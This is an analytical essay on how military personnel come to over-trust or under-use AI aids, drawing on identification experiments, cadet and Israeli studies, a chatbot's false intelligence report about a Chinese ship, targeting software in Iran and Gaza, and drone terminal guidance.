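The alarm experiments support the prediction about false positives, but it may not hold everywhere, since the air traffic controllers could check alerts and kept responding to true ones. Frequent errors can also lead people to approve everything. In an opinion article for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with poorly explained error messages, and operators had to press a key to proceed, which they did dozens or hundreds of times a day. The machine gave six patients overdoses, three of them fatal, and one operator restarted it several times without realising that each restart delivered another overdose. If an AI aid asks for confirmation at every step, its users may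 develop the same habit. Giving similar units the same object detector with different thresholds would show whether false positives reduce use or only reduce checking.

The damage from early errors is less certain. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey helped popularise the term "algorithm aversion" with a paper on people who avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. But the classic experiments were short, and in Lee's model of the pasteurisation plant, use can recover once trust does. A better test would show two groups the same number of errors, one group at the start and the other near the end, and then follow both for several months. The game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) could be adapted for this. Its players command a force with suggestions from two AI advisers and have 30 seconds for each decision.

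Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft identification experiment gives some support to the prediction about workload. Participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time or could see less of the aircraft. Relying more on advice can be sensible when one's own view is poor, but it becomes dangerous when the same conditions also impair the aid, as when smoke hides a vehicle from both the operator and the software.

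The simplest workaround for an unreliable AI aid is to ask it again. Suppose a language model gives a usable answer on 60 percent of attempts, and an analyst tries up to three times. If the attempts are independent, the analyst gets a usable answer 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³). A unit that logs only the final result of each task would record 94 percent reliability for software that fails on 40 percent of attempts. Comparing that log with a record of every attempt would test this prediction.

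The prediction of a policy swing depends heavily on the Patriot case. After Vincennes, the Navy changed its displays and training instead of abandoning Aegis, and after Gettysburg it paid for repairs. Horowitz and Kahn note that Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned all answers generated by ChatGPT because so many contained subtle errors. This civilian example fits the prediction better than the Navy cases do, though the ban didn't follow an accident. The prediction would be wrong if commanders responded to an accident with an AI aid by restricting only the function that had gone wrong.

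### Why hidden errors could lead to over-reliance

A rival prediction is that people will rely too much on AI aids, rather than stop using them, because they won't notice the errors. Suppose an object detector mislabels 5 percent of vehicles and the operator sees every mistake. A summarising tool gets 10 percent of its summaries wrong, but the staff notice only one in ten of those. The detector appears 95 percent reliable and the summariser 99 percent, so the staff will probably trust the summariser more, although it is wrong twice as often.

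In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write that AI often errs by producing plausible but false output, which is one reason researchers worry more about automation bias than about aversion. They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An aid whose errors nobody notices would seem consistently accurate, so people should make more of these errors with it too.

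Both predictions could hold in the same headquarters, with analysts neglecting the detector and accepting the summaries. Instructors could test both predictions in an exercise by planting obvious and well-hidden errors and measuring how much people used each tool. Over-reliance may not last, because commanders could go straight from trusting the summaries to banning them if an inquiry uncovers years of hidden errors at once.

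### An experiment with 9,000 adults

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, whose final version appeared in 2024, was much larger than most studies of automation bias, with about 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten timed rounds. In most rounds, the participant answered, received advice and could then change the answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The experimenters said that this adviser had either been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

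Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

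The curve alone doesn't show who used the advice well, however, because changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. A supplementary analysis sorted the changes by whether they corrected a mistake or introduced one. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were corrections rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. This suggests that experience helped them tell right advice from wrong.

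Less skilled people also changed their answers more often after AI advice, as Lee and Moray's account would predict. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every practice round right.

The results are weak evidence about soldiers. Participants averaged only 53 percent during practice, barely better than guessing, whereas a military identification team would have trained for the job. Participants also had no crewmates, orders or months of experience with one aid. The experimenters didn't assign people's AI background, so other differences between experts and beginners could explain part of the curve. The top end of the curve also depends on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

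### Experiments with military personnel

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country experiment.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Followed the AI when its advice was wrong (estimate from a statistical model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
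| Coded as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all AI rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. Military training may be the reason, but the experiment can't establish that, because the cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit and took part three years after the public, when AI tools had become far more common.

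The figures for rejecting right advice probably aren't strong evidence of disuse, because they seem to include people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). If the advice was right in half of these, the cadets "rejected" right advice nearly nine times out of ten. Cadets scored 77 percent in practice, so most of them must already have agreed with it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often cadets refused a correction they needed.

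Refusing the advice was also a good strategy, because an aid that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than a coin toss. A cadet who ignored it would lose nothing on average. The figures don't show whether the advice made anyone's final answers more accurate, but advice that poor was unlikely to.

Evidence of aversion is stronger in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which reports two experiments that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the aid. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy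 collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Approving fewer strikes when the information comes from the aid rather than from officers counts as disuse only if the aid deserved as much trust as the officers. People in an experiment may also be more careful than staff who have to work through a long list of targets before their shift ends.

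AI labels may have little effect when people can easily see the answer. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The software made no significant difference in fairly simple scenes where participants trusted their own eyes. This result fits the finding that confident people change their answers less, but it is weak evidence about confusing scenes, where an aid would be most useful.

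All these experiments tested labels or recommendations about specific targets. An officer can check a label against the picture in seconds, but checking a long written summary may take hours, so he could be far more likely to accept a mistake in the summary.

### When a remedy helps people tell right advice from wrong

A remedy can change how much people trust an aid without helping them recognise its mistakes. Suppose a crew accepts 70 percent of an aid's right advice and 50 percent of its wrong advice. The table shows how many times in 100 the crew would reject right advice or accept wrong advice after each of three remedies.

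| Effect of the remedy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Mistakes if the aid is right 80% of the time | Mistakes if it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 34 | 42 |
| Raises trust | 90% | 70% | 22 | 46 |
| Lowers trust | 50% | 30% | 46 | 38 |
| Improves discrimination | 90% | 30% | 14 | 22 |

Raising people's trust in an aid helps if the aid is good and does harm if it is bad, and lowering trust does the reverse. Making people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice helps in both cases. A study that measures only how often people accept advice can't distinguish this improvement from a change in trust.

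#### Stated confidence

A confidence figure helps if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose an aid identifies 80 of 100 targets correctly. If it shows "80 percent" beside every target, the crew learns how much to trust it overall but not which answers to check. If it accurately shows 95 percent for half the targets and 65 percent for the others, the 65 percent group will contain 17.5 of the 20 errors on average, so the crew could catch most of the errors by checking only that half.

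The West Point cadets responded to a cruder signal, the experimenters' description of the adviser's testing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent). The ratio is more reliable than the rates, because another table in the paper gives a much higher overall rate of 14 percent. Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as good calibration. It shows that the cadets cared about testing, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so following it couldn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

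*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes a signal that would tell a user when to take an AI's advice and when to decide without it. The signal improved results on data from earlier studies, but the researchers left its effect on live users for future work. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) proposes combining the AI's confidence with the person's. Both approaches depend on accurate confidence figures, and a figure that a language model writes as part of its answer can be as wrong as the rest of the answer.

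#### Explanations

In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between the aid and the human officers. According to a reader's comment below the Schneier post, this information included three pieces of source data for each strike. Explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract. But the gap's disappearance shows only that participants came to treat the aid more like a human source. To show that they had become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, they would also have to reject more of the aid's wrong recommendations.

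Students in Dzindolet's research became more forgiving of their detector once they knew why it might fail, even when it performed badly. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A fluent paragraph defending a recommendation may only make a wrong answer more persuasive. An explanation is therefore most useful when it points to something the crew can check, such as a drone image and its timestamp.

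#### Training with staged failures

Instructors can plant wrong answers in an exercise and then show crews what gave them away. Lyell and Coiera's finding about varying accuracy indirectly supports this, because it suggests that people stay more alert if they sometimes see an aid fail. For the practice to help crews tell right answers from wrong ones, the planted failures must resemble real failures and contain clues that a crew can learn.

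If the failures planted in training contain no clues that would help a crew recognize them, the crew learns only that the aid is sometimes wrong. Planting too many failures could also cause disuse. A crew that trains with an aid that is wrong 30 percent of the time may reject far too many recommendations from one that is wrong 5 percent of the time in service. The Patriot soldiers' confidence that they had overcome automation bias shows a change in attitude, but only a test that mixes right and wrong recommendations could show a change in skill. Crews would have to repeat the training whenever an update changed how the aid fails.

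#### Deciding before seeing the advice

An operator who judges a track before seeing the aid's answer gives the crew a second opinion that the aid hasn't influenced. Suppose the operator is right about 80 percent of tracks and the aid about 90 percent, that each track is either friendly or hostile, and that their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 74 tracks in 100, and about 97 percent of those shared answers will be right. The crew can spend its time on the 26 disagreements. If it resolves 80 percent of them correctly, it will be right about 93 tracks in 100, compared with 90 if it always followed the aid.

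Without time to check, the crew gains much less. The aid will be right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, so an operator who sticks to his first answer out of pride would do worse than one who followed the aid. The aircraft identification experiments can't show whether deciding first helps, because every participant answered before seeing any advice. But deciding first isn't complete protection, since some participants still switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

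Deciding first is hardest with intelligence summaries, because an officer would have to read all the original reports, and the summary would then save him no time. He could instead pick a random sample of summaries and read the original reports for those before opening them. If 10 percent of summaries are wrong and he can recognise the errors, checking ten gives him a 65 percent chance of finding at least one wrong summary. A staff that did this for several months could estimate how often the summaries are wrong, including errors that events would never have revealed.

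## How crews have used AI aids and AI-guided drones in service

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The staff involved relied too much on the AI's answer rather than ignoring it.

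### The false report about a Chinese ship

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives a detailed summary of CNN's account:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
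3. The analyst used AI again to put this finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off.

Accounts differ on who gathered the evidence. Ynetnews reports that the chatbot combined the sources, as does the shipping journalist Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in The Indian Express, reports that the analyst gave the chatbot the combined material. An analyst who had supplied all the material could have checked the answer against it. If the chatbot found some of the material itself, the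 analyst may not have known what it had used.

CNN couldn't determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Its story relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. The other outlets were retelling CNN's story, so they don't independently confirm it.

One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes the more defensible prediction of a significant diplomatic incident.

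#### Why people believed it

Keating considers the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst better than the commanders. Officials apparently learned that AI had helped produce the report only when they examined it, so trust in AI probably wasn't why the commanders believed it. They believed a familiar kind of document from a colleague, much as the air warfare officer aboard USS Vincennes believed the people around him. Using AI to format the report made this more likely by removing any sign that the conclusion had come from a chatbot.

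Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers were failing to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

Research on civilians suggests why an analyst might not check an AI's answer. According to Defense One, researchers at Wharton found that people using language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results, and sometimes rely on an answer they know is wrong. A Princeton paper found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives those users false confidence and reinforces their existing biases. An analyst who already suspects a ship could therefore become more suspicious without any new evidence.

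As with alarms, the base rate also affects how much anyone should have believed the chatbot. A finding about a ship already under strong suspicion is far more credible than one that turns up when an analyst runs hundreds of ordinary ships through the software. A commander who saw only the finished report couldn't tell which had happened.

#### Who caught it, and what changed

If officials learned about the chatbot only by examining the report, they can't have examined it because they distrusted AI. They may have been checking the evidence one last time before a risky operation.

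They had time for that look because a cargo ship is slow. At 14 knots it covers about 26 kilometres in an hour, so waiting an hour would probably have made little difference to the boarding party.

Months after the episode, officials told CNN that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies were still using different tools with inconsistent safety standards, and that there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it. One source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Veteran officials blamed pressure to produce reports quickly, and thought younger analysts might trust the tools more. Comparing error rates between younger and older analysts would provide better evidence than these informed opinions.

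### Targeting software in Iran and Gaza

Some of the information behind a recommendation also failed to reach the people who needed it before the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. Keating writes that the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. American forces struck 1,000 targets that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and targeting software. Project Maven had begun much more narrowly, with software that recognises objects in images (computer vision). The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that the project's first chief chose computer vision to demonstrate what future war would look like.

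The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, attributes the strike mainly to people missing an intelligence analyst's note that the target was a school and to military systems not sharing information with one another. Keating says outdated data was the likely cause. As with the identification faults aboard USS Gettysburg, somebody knew the important fact, but it didn't reach the people who decided to fire.

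A staff working from a paper list could have missed the same note, so this isn't yet a clear case of over-reliance on AI. It would be one if investigators showed that an officer accepted Maven's recommendation without a check that would have found the note.

Planners can choose fixed targets well before a war, so a rate of 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't mean that people had only 86 seconds to check each one. If a proper check takes two hours, 25 people could check 1,000 targets in two 40-hour weeks. Early checks can go out of date, so somebody must repeat them for any building whose use may have changed.

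Palantir has since upgraded the software so that it reviews its underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. The second review will help only if it uses information that the first one lacked.

The stronger report of over-reliance comes from Gaza. According to Keating, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that early in the war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system designed to identify Hamas targets. They did so despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

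That seems to conflict with the Israeli experiments in which military personnel were less willing to approve strikes based on an AI aid than on human intelligence. Both findings could be right, since staff working through a long list of targets may be less careful than people in an experiment. It is also unclear whether the people approving targets knew about the error rate.

### When a drone pilot hands over control

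A drone pilot can often see the software's mistakes, because a drone that loses its target visibly veers off or misses. Many attack-drone pilots in Ukraine steer by live video over a radio link, which jamming, trees or buildings can cut just as the drone dives. Automatic terminal guidance takes over for this last stretch. In a simple version:

1. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen.
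2. The drone's computer stores that patch of the image and searches each new video frame for the closest match.
3. The computer steers the drone to keep the target in the right place in the picture.
4. If the link fails, the drone continues its attack. If the link holds and the design allows it, the pilot can cancel the attack or steer by hand again.

This kind of tracker doesn't distinguish between friendly, enemy and civilian vehicles, so the pilot still identifies the target. Smoke or a similar vehicle nearby can draw the tracker off the target.

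The pilot also has to decide when to hand over to the tracker. If the camera has a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,000 pixels wide, a vehicle six metres long spans only six pixels at 500 metres and 20 at 150 metres. Waiting gives the tracker a better picture to match, but the link may fail before the pilot can mark the target.

#### When steering by hand is the better choice

Suppose a pilot hits 80 percent of targets if the link survives and none if it fails, while the guidance hits 60 percent either way.

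| Chance that the link survives | Hits when the pilot steers | Hits with guidance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76% | 60% | Pilot |
| 75% | 60% | 60% | Equal |
| 30% | 24% | 60% | Guidance |

A pilot who steers by hand on a quiet front and uses the guidance under heavy jamming has calibrated trust, even if he leaves the guidance off on most flights. Steering by hand when the link had only a 30 percent chance of surviving would be disuse. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam, so its pilot has less need of the guidance, however good it is. Researchers can therefore learn little about trust from how often pilots switch the guidance on unless they also know the state of the link.

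#### Rejecting the drone or rejecting its AI

A unit can abandon an AI-guided drone even if it has no complaint about the AI. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, and half crash or lose contact before they reach the target area. Of the 50 that arrive, 80 percent hit their targets, for a total of 40 hits. Of 100 older drones without guidance, 90 reach the target area and pilots score hits with half of them, for a total of 45. The unit would be right to choose the older drone, even though the guidance hits more often than its pilots do once a drone reaches the target area.

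With the same guidance, the older drone would score 72 hits (90 × 0.8). A unit that preferred this combination would be rejecting the newer drone's airframe or radio, while a unit that kept the guided drone but flew it by hand would be rejecting the AI. A unit that stops ordering the guided drone could be doing either, or reacting to its price, range or supply of spare parts.

Flight logs could separate these reasons if they recorded where each drone failed, whether the pilot engaged the guidance, and whether he took back control. They would also be better evidence than the maker's or the unit's explanation, since a maker may prefer to blame jamming or poor training, and a unit that has lost many drones may blame everything on the product. Logs can still mislead if pilots use the guidance mainly on the hardest flights. The guidance could then show a lower hit rate than manual flying even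 if it would do better on the same targets.

### Trust in AI in the US Air Force

Public discussion around the US Air Force in September 2026 was mostly about trusting AI too little. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a series of steps by themselves. Barrett reports that a panel on counter-drone defences, which included Michael Hiatt of Epirus, conceded that trust is hard to build while the industry is still working out its own AI policies. The panelists' remarks are not evidence of how airmen use AI.

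Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force until 2025, said at a discussion in July that if AI becomes better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", Military Times reports. But he said one must first be confident that the AI is better. His standard is close to that of the rational decision maker, which Dzindolet and colleagues use to define disuse.

The confidence Kendall asks for requires a lot of testing. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that it fires at fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless targets therefore takes about 3,000 trials with harmless targets and no mistakes. An update that changes how the system identifies targets would mean repeating the tests.

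The trials must also resemble combat. Kendall gave the example of a soldier on a rifle range deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets, which he could easily imagine AI doing perfectly. On a range, somebody has decided in advance which targets are hostile, but a crew in combat has to work that out from incomplete evidence. He also described flying in an F-16 controlled by an AI that he judged as good as the experienced pilot it was flying against. That supports trusting AI to manoeuvre an aircraft but has little bearing on whether AI can identify a target.

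Kendall's most useful proposal was to monitor operators in simulations, recording their decisions and whether each intervention was necessary. Instructors would also have to count the AI's wrong actions that operators failed to stop. Without that count, a programme meant to make airmen comfortable with AI could appear to succeed only because they had stopped intervening.

Pressure from superiors makes it harder to measure how much personnel trust AI tools. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian personnel. An analyst may use a chatbot because his superiors expect it, much as Patriot crews used automatic mode when Army guidance made it the default.

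### How the predictions have held up

These cases bear on the five predictions about AI aids unevenly, and also on the rival prediction that hidden errors lead to over-reliance.

| Prediction | Evidence from service | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| False positives reduce use | Personnel reportedly kept approving Lavender's targets despite known errors | Weak evidence against |
| Early errors do lasting damage to trust | Would need records of the same users over months | Not tested |
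| A heavy workload increases reliance | Officials blamed pressure to produce intelligence quickly | Weak support |
| Workarounds hide unreliability | Would need a log of failed attempts as well as finished work | Not tested |
| Policy swings to a blanket restriction after an accident | Palantir changed Maven after Minab, and the Pentagon kept expanding its use of AI | Evidence against |
| Hidden errors lead to over-reliance | The chatbot's mistake passed through the analyst and into military planning | Supported by one case |

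Lavender is weak evidence about how crews respond to false positives because its errors mainly harmed people in Gaza. A false missile alarm interrupts the crew that hears it, which gives them a reason to ignore later alarms. But an officer who approves a mistaken target may never find out, and approving a target takes less work than checking it.

Over-reliance is better documented than distrust in these cases, but it is also easier to document. An analyst who believes a chatbot's false answer can set aircraft in motion, and several people may later describe the incident to a reporter. If an analyst distrusts the chatbot and ignores a correct warning about a ship, the ship continues on its way and there may be no incident to report.
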